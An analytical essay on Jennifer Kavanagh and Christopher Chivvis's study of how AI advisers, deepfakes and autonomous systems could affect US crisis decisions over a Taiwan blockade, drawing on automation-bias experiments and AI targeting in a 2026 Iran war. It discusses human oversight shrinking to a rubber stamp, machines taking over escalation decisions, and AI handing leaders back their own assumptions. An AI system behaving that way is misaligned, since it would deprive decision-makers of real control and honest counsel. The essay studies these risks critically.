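# Jennifer Kavanagh on AI in national security crisis decision-making

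## Kavanagh's career, Truth Decay and the Taiwan exercise

Jennifer Kavanagh is an American political scientist who works on US military strategy, defense budgets and the deployment of American forces abroad. She directs military analysis at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that argues for using military force sparingly. Little of her work is about AI. In June 2024, while at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, she and her colleague Christopher Chivvis published a short article on how AI might affect the people who advise a US president during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They were concerned partly about false information and the public's reaction to it, a subject on which Kavanagh had co-written a long study in 2018.

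Kavanagh studied government at Harvard and earned a doctorate in political science and public policy at the University of Michigan. At the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that has long worked for the US military, she led projects on deterrence, military interventions and the posture of US forces. She directed RAND's Army Strategy program for three years, according to her Just Security contributor profile. She also co-founded and led its Countering Truth Decay Initiative, a group of projects on polarization, disinformation and civic development, according to her Carnegie Endowment staff profile. At Carnegie she joined the American Statecraft Program, which Chivvis directs, and wrote on defense strategy in Asia and the Middle East.

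The AI article appeared on June 17, 2024. About two weeks later, *Jennifer Kavanagh joins Defense Priorities as a senior fellow* (Kavanagh and King, 2024) announced her move. Edward King is the organization's president. In the announcement, Kavanagh wrote that hard power has a role in protecting US interests, but one "much narrower than what we observe today." Supporters of this position call it restraint, and it appears in far more of her writing than AI does.

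### The Taiwan exercise

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, ask the reader to imagine an advanced AI system taking part in a meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. An AI adviser of this kind gives senior officials analysis or recommended courses of action, but the officials make the final decision. A related term, "human in the loop," means that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. The main danger in the crisis they describe is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Escalation is unintended when neither side wanted it.

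The two authors invented a crisis in which China blockades Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, and brought together technology and regional experts to think it through. They wanted to know how the spread of AI would affect the speed of decisions, each side's perception of the other, the contest for influence among government agencies, and groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on one view without testing the alternatives.

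The scenario offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. It also included a forged video and a US intelligence finding that an AI system was deep in China's decision-making chain, with no human in the loop. The experts wanted to question the assistant before they would trust it, and they found Chinese intentions very hard to read once a machine might be making the decisions.

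Chivvis and Kavanagh do not report how they chose the experts, who the experts were or how many took part. They also do not say how long the session lasted, what instructions the participants had, or how the discussion was recorded and analyzed. They mention no second group that faced the same blockade without AI, so a reader cannot separate the effects of AI from the ordinary confusion of a crisis. The AI assistant was imaginary, so the experts reacted to a description rather than to the output of a working system.

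The Carnegie video page *Is AI the Future of National Security?* (Chivvis, 2024) calls the exercise a "simulation." The article itself describes a workshop and discussions, so "guided discussion" is probably more accurate. The authors fairly call the result an "initial survey," since a discussion among experts can turn up possibilities that nobody had considered but cannot show how likely they are.

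### Truth Decay

The 2018 study is much longer and rests on more evidence, though it too is exploratory. Kavanagh and Rich (2018), in *Truth Decay*, gave that name to the shrinking role of facts and analysis in American public life. Michael Rich was then RAND's president. They define Truth Decay as a set of four trends that reinforce one another:

1. Disagreement grows about facts and about well-supported interpretations of them. Between 2001 and 2015, the share of Americans who told Gallup that it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 64 to 54 percent, while the evidence for vaccine safety got stronger.
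2. The line between opinion and fact blurs. Newspapers run commentary that looks like news reporting, and advertisers buy space for "sponsored content" that looks like articles.
3. Opinion and personal experience grow in volume relative to fact, and so gain influence. When television news expanded to 24 hours a day, commentary filled most of the extra time.
4. Trust declines in sources of information that people used to respect. In 1964, 77 percent of Americans trusted the government to do what is right always or most of the time. By 2017 about 20 percent did.

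The first trend covers only disagreement that increases where the evidence has stayed the same or improved. Kavanagh and Rich do not object to skepticism or to scientists who change their minds when new data arrive.

They name four causes. The first is people's long-standing bias toward information that confirms what they already believe. The second is change in the information system, through social media, the 24-hour news cycle and the wide circulation of disinformation, which they define as deliberately spread falsehoods. Third, schools have many other demands on them and have not kept up in teaching students how to judge sources. Fourth, political and social polarization gives each side its own account of the facts. They add that some actors, including foreign governments, make matters worse for political or economic gain. They see "fake news" as only a symptom and think stopping it would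 probably not restore respect for facts.

Kavanagh and Rich consider the most damaging consequences of Truth Decay to be the erosion of civil discourse, political paralysis, the withdrawal of citizens from public life, and uncertainty about national policy. Two of these bear on foreign affairs. Policymaking gets worse and slower without shared facts, and allies and adversaries may come to doubt the United States' commitments if they cannot tell what it will do. Kavanagh and Rich describe a feedback system in which the consequences can strengthen the trends and the trends can strengthen the causes.

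To see whether these trends were new, Kavanagh and Rich compared the 2000s and 2010s with three earlier periods: the 1880s and 1890s, the 1920s and 1930s, and the 1960s and early 1970s. In all three they found that the volume of opinion grew and the line between opinion and fact blurred, usually alongside a new kind of journalism or a new medium. Trust in institutions had also fallen before, most clearly during the Vietnam War and Watergate, but from a higher level and across fewer institutions. They found no evidence that disagreement about facts rose in the earlier periods, and suggested that this might be what sets the present apart. But as they acknowledge, there is almost no good polling on such questions from those decades, so disagreement could have risen without leaving much of a record.

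Kavanagh and Rich acknowledge most of the study's other limits. They built the framework from discussions with about 170 people, 145 of them RAND researchers, and then checked it against more than 250 articles and books and against existing polls. They revised and recombined their hypotheses but rejected none, so the review refined the framework more than it tested it. Of the four trends, only the decline in trust had solid data over time. Nobody had measured the volume of disinformation well enough to say how much it had grown. On the consequences, they had figures that pointed to growing political paralysis, such as a long rise in filibusters, but only scattered examples of a decline in civil discourse. They could not show that Truth Decay had caused either.

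### The forged video

During the military crisis in the Taiwan scenario, a video appears to show Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. The video is a deepfake, a term for video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

In Chivvis and Kavanagh's account, officials in Washington cannot immediately tell whether the video is real, because they know China can make a convincing forgery. Chivvis and Kavanagh think it quite possible that officials would disregard suspect videos altogether, given how much false material already circulates. But the public may still react to seeing Taiwan's president in custody and demand a tougher response, putting pressure on congressional leaders and the White House. Officials must then deal with the outcry, whatever they think of the video. Any proof of the forgery may come too late to stop the demands, and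 the president's advisers may have few options. China's purpose hardly affects this outcome. Beijing might release the video to suggest that the contest was already over, and make Washington more hostile instead.

Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the combination of doubt about the video and public anger to slow decisions down, and they present it as one of the ways AI could do so. This is only half convincing. Doubt would slow officials, but an angry public would push them to act soon. A president who feared looking weak might just as well move before the intelligence agencies had finished their work, and the exercise doesn't settle which is more likely.

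The article's account of the public reaction also rests on different evidence from its account of the AI assistant. The authors could watch the experts ask how the assistant worked, as advisers might. No one in the room could show how voters or members of Congress would behave, so the participants had to imagine the public reaction. Their view may well be right, but it is an argument rather than an observation.

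The case looks like an illustration of Truth Decay, but Chivvis and Kavanagh do not mention the concept, so the connection is an inference. Others at RAND have drawn similar connections. Helmus (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, cited the four trends as a reason to expect that deepfakes would find "a highly susceptible audience." Williams and McCulloch (2023), in *Truth Decay and National Security*, argued that the declining role of facts was eroding national security in general. In October 2024 the trade publication Biometric Update quoted RAND Europe researchers who wrote that deepfakes and disinformation campaigns "fuel truth decay."

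Of the Truth Decay trends, the decline in trust fits the video best. A correction works only if people believe whoever issues it, here the US government, perhaps with help from news organizations that many Americans also distrust. The growing volume of opinion fits too, since commentary on the arrest would spread much faster than any forensic finding. Disagreement about facts fits less well. In the first hours nobody has good evidence either way, and doubt at that stage is healthy by Kavanagh and Rich's own standard. The trend would apply only later, if many people still believed in the arrest after investigators had disproved it. The blurring of opinion and fact fits least, because a forged arrest is simply a falsehood. In the 2018 framework, disinformation from a foreign government belongs among the causes of Truth Decay.

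Truth Decay also builds up over decades, while the video does its damage in hours. One way to combine the two works is to treat low trust as something a forger exploits. On that reading, better detection software would help officials more than the public, because people who distrust the government have little reason to accept its verdict on a video.

The 2018 study also gives two reasons for doubt. First, in the 1890s the newspaper owners William Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer competed for readers with exaggerated and invented stories, which became known as "yellow journalism". Kavanagh and Rich note that most historians reject the claim, made by some, that these stories helped bring on the Spanish-American War of 1898, so they are a doubtful precedent for the Taiwan video. Second, the research Kavanagh and Rich reviewed suggests that disinformation does more to shape new opinions than to change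 settled ones. People have no settled belief about an arrest they have only just heard about, so many might accept that it happened. But some Americans will have decided whether the United States should fight for Taiwan long before the video appears.

### Evidence on deepfakes

The scenario depends on three claims: that viewers cannot spot a good forgery, that the forgery changes what they want from their government, and that a correction fails to undo the effect. The evidence for the first is strong. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published a week before the US election of November 2024, describes an experiment with nearly 1,300 North Americans. Researchers showed them real and synthetic images, audio and video, and asked which was which. All the synthetic items came from publicly available tools. The participants were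 right 51.2 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They did worst on still images (49 percent) and best on video with sound (55 percent). They were also significantly less accurate when the speech was in a language they did not know. A video of an arrest in Taipei would probably be in Mandarin, which most Americans do not speak. The tools in the test date from early 2024 or before, and forgeries have become easier to make since then, so viewers today would probably do worse.

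The second claim is weaker. Helmus reviewed the experiments available by 2022. In one of the largest, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested more than 7,000 people and found that they were more likely to believe an event had happened after watching a fake video of it than after reading a written account. The effects on their attitudes and intentions were small. Another study found that deepfakes were no better than text or audio at convincing people of made-up scandals. If these results carried over to a blockade, many viewers would believe the arrest had happened, but fairly few would change their minds about what Washington should do. The results may not carry over, since Wittenberg and colleagues warned that deepfakes could be more persuasive outside the laboratory, and no experiment reproduces a week in which war with China seems possible. Even a small shift in opinion could matter a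 good deal if it came from people who call their representatives.

Real incidents offer a rougher test of the Taiwan scenario. On May 22, 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and caused confusion, some panic and a brief fall in the US stock market. The image was soon debunked and did little lasting damage. CSIS argues that it could have done more harm in a society with less trust in official sources, which is close to the logic of the Taiwan scenario but remains speculation. The brief also describes how someone used live face-swapping software to pose as the mayor of Kyiv, Vitali Klitschko, in video calls with the mayors of several major European cities. The impersonator targeted officials directly and did not need to influence public opinion. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not discuss that route, though it could be quicker than the one they describe.

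Gary Geipel's *The Post-Truth Information Environment, Artificial Intelligence, and International Security* (2025) applies the idea of truth decay directly to AI and war. Geipel points to the Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities that year, when hundreds of thousands of young Americans appeared to conclude from TikTok posts that World War III was at hand. The example supports the part of the scenario in which a large public reaches an alarming conclusion on very poor evidence during a real crisis. But the posts did not have to include a deepfake to have this effect, and the reaction was fear of a wider war, whereas Chivvis and Kavanagh assume a public that wants a tougher response. Frightened voters might press a president to stay out. Geipel's paper consists of scenarios, argument and illustrative examples, and it does not measure how many people held the belief or whether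 it influenced any official.

Geipel does agree with Chivvis and Kavanagh about corrections. He writes that they rarely undo all the damage of a false report, and cites coverage of the war in Gaza, where this happened "even in the absence of deepfakes." Research on corrections is more encouraging. Helmus cites a review by Nathan Walter and colleagues of 24 attempts to correct health misinformation on social media, which found that corrections can reduce its effects. Health rumors, however, tend to last for months or years, so a correction can still do some good after a week, which may be too late in a blockade. The claim that the truth would come too late is therefore plausible, but it depends on how fast officials could disprove the video and how fast they had to decide. A live appearance by Taiwan's president might settle the matter within hours, if the blockade had not cut the island's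 communications.

Deepfakes may also be the wrong thing to worry about. In 2022 Helmus described "shallow" fakes, which people make with ordinary editing, as perhaps the more pressing threat. His example is a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, slowed down so that she seemed drunk. It was not very realistic and did not have to be, because it confirmed what its audience already thought of her. He added that a good deepfake took months of work, expensive equipment and thousands of images of the target. Most of those obstacles have since shrunk, as he expected. By late 2024, according to a CSIS brief, half an hour of synthetic audio in a chosen person's voice cost less than $10. Yet the same brief reports that the use of deepfakes had grown more slowly in false narratives than in financial fraud, because old methods such as editing real footage or sharing it out of context still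 worked well and cost little. A forger who wanted to show chaos in Taipei could use film of an old protest. The political problem for Washington would be much the same as with a deepfake, and software that looks for signs of AI would not flag the footage.

General distrust may matter more than any single forgery. Helmus describes an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick in which people who watched a deepfake were more likely to be left uncertain than deceived, and their uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. CSIS reports that Russia's use of AI-enabled deception has made Ukrainians more skeptical of everything they see online, and that both sides in the war between Israel and Hamas have often dismissed real footage as fake. Researchers call the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend." In the Taiwan scenario, such distrust could weaken the outcry, since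 people who doubt every video have less reason to demand action over one. But if Chinese forces really did arrest Taiwan's president, Beijing could call the footage a deepfake, and US officials would have to convince Congress and the public that it was genuine before they could use it to justify a response.

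## How an AI adviser could change debate among a president's advisers

In the scenario with the forged video, the president's advisers also have an AI assistant. Chivvis and Kavanagh expected it to affect how fast the advisers decide, how freely they disagree and which department has the most influence. Two years after their article, the US military used AI throughout a war with Iran, though mainly to find and strike targets. Researchers have tested how far cadets and ordinary citizens defer to a machine's advice in a military task.

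### Speed

Software can sort and summarize far more reports than a staff can read, and it can find patterns that people would miss. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, argued in November 2023 that AI "can help accelerate the speed of commanders' decisions" and make them better and more accurate. Chivvis and Kavanagh quote her and agree that AI could save time on analysis. But they expect it to create work as well, because a system that sorts data also produces more of it, and in a crisis someone has to check the new material and combine it with everything else.

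In their workshop, for example, the experts asked how the hypothetical assistant worked and also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room. The assistant's advice added another opinion to the discussion, and the experts had to trust the assistant before it could save them any time.

Much of this delay may have come from the experts' unfamiliarity with the assistant. They first encountered it in the middle of a crisis, and nobody could fully answer their questions because the assistant was imaginary. Officials who had worked with a real system for a year would have settled most of those questions beforehand. Chivvis and Kavanagh partly concede this, writing that hands-on experience would help officials use such tools quickly. Some delay would remain, since officials who know a system well can still be unsure whether a particular recommendation is sound.

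Evidence from the Iran war largely supports Hicks on the speed of targeting. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The main tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon office responsible for Maven and so has an interest in its success, told a House subcommittee that US forces had hit more than 13,000 targets and that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). An intelligence official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) said that image-recognition software raised the number of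 targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

There is much less evidence for Hicks's claim about quality. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early US use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The strikes in Iran did not bring a conclusive victory either. O'Connor reported that nine months after the first attack, Iran was still striking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at Carnegie, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

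Hicks and the two Carnegie authors can both be right, because they are considering different tasks. An officer looking for missile launchers knows what counts as a good answer, and colleagues can check that answer against imagery. The president's advisers have no such standard when they discuss whether to break a blockade. They have to judge what Beijing wants, what allies will accept and how much risk of nuclear war to run, and more processed data may not help them much. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes managing a battle from making strategic decisions, which require human insight into matters such as an adversary's intentions.

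Faster targeting could still put pressure on a president to act, even if AI did nothing to improve the decision about whether to act. If commanders can present a thousand vetted targets on the first morning of a crisis, a president who wants to wait loses one of the traditional reasons for waiting.

### Groupthink

Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that slow decisions could leave the United States a step behind its adversary, but they think the delay might be worthwhile if the advisers used it to argue better. An AI assistant could argue against the plan everyone favors, suggest options nobody has raised, or check that the group has considered the main alternatives. It might also counter anchoring bias, the tendency to fixate on the options presented first, and recency bias, the tendency to give most weight to whatever people heard last. If the secretary of defense opened the meeting by proposing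 naval escorts and the last speaker reported that Chinese missiles were moving, those two items could easily dominate the discussion. A longer list of options would reduce their influence.

The same assistant could also keep advisers from speaking up. One of the experts compared it to having Henry Kissinger, the formidable secretary of state of the 1970s, at the table. An intelligence analyst who thinks the AI is all-knowing may hesitate to contradict it, especially when time is short, and the group may settle on the AI's recommendation while its most experienced members keep quiet. Anchoring could also return if the advisers consult the AI before they have said anything themselves, because they may fixate on its first proposal.

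In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), a political scientist who has edited a book on crisis decision-making with Hillary Clinton, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." The Kissinger comparison misses this problem because Kissinger had views of his own. A president who asks an assistant for the best way to break the blockade will probably get several ways to break it, and the question of whether to break it at all may never come up. Advisers who disagreed would then have to argue against both the president and an AI whose analysis seemed to be independent support for the president's conclusion. Yarhi-Milo's article is an opinion piece and doesn't test this warning, but the warning is a good reason to doubt that a longer list of options always means a wider debate.

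### Experiments on automation bias

The fear that advisers would defer to the machine is a fear of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared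 with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those who knew the most.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern fits this conclusion, but it includes every change of answer, even those from wrong to right. They also note that identifying aircraft is a job for relatively junior personnel, not White House officials.

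In a later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds and the public in 9.0 percent, but those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the researchers estimated about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

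Both groups seemed to reject correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who kept an answer after correct advice, and many of those respondents may already have been right. The totals are about as large as they would be if the researchers had included every easier round with an AI adviser. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from respondents' confidence in their own first answers.

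Neither experiment tested people close to the president's level. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior people, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Their trust in AI was moderate. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, and it fell to 0.47 when the technology carried the greatest risk to civilians. However, Lushenko asked about a new military technology that the Army used in a large war, so the answers are more relevant to weapons and surveillance than to an assistant in a policy meeting. He also measured the trust that officers reported, which may not match how they would behave.

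All three studies tested people one at a time, so they did not test for groupthink. An official who would privately reject a machine's advice might still go along with it if the secretary of defense had just praised it. The aircraft task also had a correct answer, so the researchers could identify mistakes. In a blockade, nobody would know the correct answer until much later, if ever, so even a careful observer could struggle to tell excessive deference from good sense.

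### Influence among departments

Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect an AI adviser to shift influence among the State Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An AI system reflects its builders' assumptions, often unintentionally, so the department with the best system brings its own way of seeing a problem into the meeting. The best system is likely to belong to the department with the most money, which could well be the Defense Department.

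In an invented example, the Defense and State Departments each bring an AI adviser to the meeting on the blockade, and both systems have the same reports on Chinese ships. The Defense Department's developers trained theirs on war plans and military exercises and told it to rank options by how well they preserve US military advantage. It recommends that the Navy escort merchant ships within three days, because China's position will get stronger each week. The State Department's developers trained theirs on diplomatic cables and records of past negotiations and told it to rank options by how well they keep allies together and avoid war. It recommends sanctions and an offer of talks, because an escort mission might lead to shooting before Japan has agreed to help.

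The two systems give different advice because their developers gave them different goals and different records to learn from, not because either made a factual error. Suppose the Defense Department spent ten times as much on its system as the State Department did, so that it can plot every ship and estimate losses day by day, while the State Department's system produces a page of general advice. The president may mistake the extra detail for better judgment. An alert adviser could expose the difference in goals by asking each system to rank the options by the other department's goal.

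There is some evidence that the choice of system matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which language models differed widely in their foreign-policy recommendations and the same model's advice varied with the country it was advising. Those tests did not compare systems that rival departments had built, so they support only the first step of the argument.

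The departments may also end up with similar models. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes agreements since late 2024 under which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI supply models for US national security work. If the State Department bought the model that the Defense Department already used, some of the assumptions built into both departments' systems would come from the company that made it. The departments could still give the model different data and instructions, but part of the influence that Chivvis and Kavanagh expect a wealthy department to gain might go to a technology firm instead.

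Erskine and Miller think the 18 organizations in the US intelligence community, many of them protective of their independence, will probably develop their own AI systems. A president might then receive several conflicting AI assessments. That would weaken any single department's influence and might protect against groupthink, but someone would have to take the time to work out why the assessments differed. The effects that Chivvis and Kavanagh describe can therefore conflict, and officials may not be able to have fast decisions, open debate and a balance among departments all at once.

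### Training and the human in the loop

Chivvis and Kavanagh's main remedy inside the US government is training. Officials who have used a system before a crisis would know where it works well and where it fails, and would need less time to interpret its advice. The two authors think this experience could determine whether AI helps or harms.

West Point cadets, who study AI as part of their education, resisted bad advice better than the public did. That is encouraging, but the study did not assign training at random, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Cadets might differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

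The earlier nine-country survey suggests that the amount of training matters. If reliance on AI peaks among people who know a little, a one-hour briefing could make an official more deferential than no briefing. Experience can also lead to over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An official whose assistant has been right for a year may stop checking it, and its first serious mistake could then come in a crisis unlike anything in that year.

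Access has grown much faster than training. According to Stanley, GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026 and had delivered training to just over 30,000 people, about one user in forty. Much of that use is routine, such as searching federal law, and users may have learned to use AI elsewhere. Cabinet secretaries are even harder to train because they have little time and usually hold office for only a few years. It might be more realistic to train the staff who prepare their briefings and to change the meeting itself, for example by having advisers state their views before they see the AI's output. Yee-Kuang Heng, whose work Erskine and Miller summarize, similarly argues that governments should both train decision-makers and reorganize the settings in which they work.

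Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that keeping a human in the loop may not stop the AI from "effectively running the show." Erskine and Miller make the same argument about nuclear weapons. A leader may keep formal authority to decide but do little more than endorse an output that nobody in the room can audit.

Experience with targeting lends this warning some support. At *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held about three months into the war, Feldstein estimated that a thousand strikes in a day would leave officers about seventy seconds for each decision if they made them one at a time. The real time was probably longer, because teams can divide the work. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on Maven early on, said on the same panel that pressure to find more targets could turn human approval into a rubber stamp. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military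 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported similar fears from a hearing in Washington that September.

The worst known case is the strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Shanahan thought that AI was probably not the root cause and that people had failed to notice that a school had moved into a building listed as a military site, though he stressed that he had few facts. Bloomberg later cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report in a newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The two accounts are compatible, since people are less likely to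 notice outdated imagery if they trust the system or have lost the colleagues who used to check it. The US commander in the region has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, and if that was so at Minab, the people who approved the strike did not catch the error.

People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A person overseeing a machine helps only if they have enough time and information to judge when it is wrong.

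### From the target list to the president

By 2026, AI was used mostly well below the level of the National Security Council. In the Iran war, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), it synthesized intelligence, helped prioritize targets and built strike packages, the detailed plans for an attack. Claude also reportedly had a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Steckler notes that its role remains unclear.

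Some of this work does reach the president. Stanley told Congress that Maven gives the same view of operations to everyone from troops in the field to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president. Shanahan said that approval of the most sensitive targets may go to the White House. This supports Chivvis and Kavanagh's expectation that a well-funded Defense Department would supply the system that others depend on. But a shared display of ships and targets is very different from an assistant that recommends whether to fight. None of these accounts describes AI advising President Trump or his cabinet on whether to attack Iran or when to stop, and none shows whether AI made his advisers more or less willing to disagree with him.

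The attack on Iran is also an imperfect guide to a crisis over Taiwan. The United States and Israel chose when to attack, and American officers had a list of targets ready. In the Taiwan scenario, China moves first and has nuclear weapons, and the president must decide whether to go to war.

The wartime pattern suggests that advisers could rely on AI without knowing it, a danger the workshop could not easily reveal. The workshop's experts questioned the assistant because they knew it was there. If analysts use AI to select and summarize intelligence before a meeting, its judgments may reach advisers in an ordinary briefing under a human official's name. The advisers would then have less reason to ask how the system worked and might lose the chance to challenge it. The delay that Chivvis and Kavanagh predicted might also disappear.

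## How AI could lead rivals to misread each other

In the Taiwan scenario, the advisers' rival may also be using AI. Chivvis and Kavanagh are less hopeful than many people that AI will reduce misperception, a mistaken reading of another state's intentions or capabilities. Others expect it to help because software can sift more information than analysts can. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that Washington could mistake a fault in a Chinese system for a deliberate attack, and that the two countries could then escalate a crisis neither wanted.

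### From malfunction to escalation

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to see the actions of others as more centralized, coordinated and intentional than they are. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that widespread overconfidence in AI could strengthen this tendency. Officials who know that China uses AI would then probably assume that the AI's designers intended any risky move, even if a bug caused it. If those officials respond as they would to a deliberate act, the crisis gets worse.

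Suppose an AI-steered Chinese patrol boat rams a freighter during the blockade because its software misjudged the distance. One adviser in Washington suggests it was an accident. Another replies that China would never have sent out boats that couldn't steer, so the collision must be a test of American resolve. The president orders a US destroyer to fire on the next boat that comes close. Chinese leaders know they ordered no attack, so they conclude that the Americans have decided to start shooting.

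The claim about human psychology has the most support. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, lists this bias as one of two that lead leaders to underestimate the risk of accidents in a crisis. The other is an exaggerated belief in their own control over events.

There is much less evidence that AI makes the bias worse. The experiments on automation bias did not test whether people believe an enemy's machine does what its owners want. Knowing that a machine was involved could even have the opposite effect. If one in ten collisions were accidental with human crews and three in ten with software, a well-informed official should be slower to suspect intent when the boats are automated. Chivvis and Kavanagh's argument therefore holds only if officials are biased as well as uncertain.

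Their workshop produced better evidence of uncertainty than of bias. The experts found China's intentions very hard to interpret, but the article does not describe them mistaking a malfunction for a decision. The authors predict that officials would probably make that mistake.

Uncertain people may also hesitate. Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University studied how emergency managers and national security professionals responded to simulated attacks. According to the university's Wilder School, they hesitated more and doubted their own abilities more when AI ran the whole attack than when human hackers did. In two other simulations, with military and policy professionals, Whyte gave an AI system authority to make decisions. The school reports that participants again hesitated and asked for more intelligence. Such a delay might give officials time to discover that a collision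 was an accident.

### The experiment on accidents with AI weapons

Chivvis and Kavanagh support their argument with *Algorithms and Influence* (2022), a paper by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, and Erik Lin-Greenberg. The paper reports two survey experiments on US national security experts about the use of AI by friendly and rival forces in a crisis between states. The experts considered an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops more deserving of retaliation than an accident that involved only human operators.

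The Carnegie article says that participants were "more willing to retaliate" after the AI accident. This is a fair summary, though saying that an accident deserves retaliation is not quite the same as being willing to order it. The article goes further in saying that the experiment "found just this," meaning the danger that officials will automatically treat an AI system's moves as intentional. But Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg describe the event as an accident and conclude that experts forgive machines' errors less readily than people's. An expert could know that the deaths were accidental and still blame the rival for using an unreliable weapon near American troops.

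Research outside the military supports this reading. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes experiments in which people judged the same accident more harshly when a machine caused it, especially if someone was physically hurt. The article suggests that people usually compare AI with perfection rather than with a person doing the same job.

The experiment therefore supports the fear of escalation better than it supports misreading as the cause. The cause matters because proof of a fault could calm the crisis if Washington had mistaken the fault for an attack, but might make things worse if Washington was angry that China had used a dangerous machine.

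Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analyzed the intelligence. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not mention this result, though it fits their own experts' reluctance to trust the hypothetical assistant. The same official could be cautious about acting on American AI but quick to punish China for an error by its AI.

### Giving up control as a threat

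The hardest part of the Taiwan scenario is the intelligence reports that China has taken humans out of its decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that a government might do this, and let others know, to show that it is committed to escalating. They call this a form of hands-tying, which means making a threat believable by giving up the freedom to back down.

The idea comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. During a blockade, Washington might doubt that Chinese officers would fire on American escort ships and risk a nuclear war. A machine programmed to fire on any escort would fire regardless of that risk, so Washington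 could avoid a fight only by keeping its ships away.

A threat of this kind can work even on an opponent who thinks it is probably a bluff. Suppose that sending escorts is worth 100 points to Washington and that a Chinese attack on them would cost 300. Washington should then send them only if the chance of an attack is below one in three. Washington puts that chance at 20 percent if Chinese officers are in charge and 90 percent if a machine is. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the machine exists, the overall risk of an attack is 34 percent. That is just above one in three, so it should keep the escorts in port.

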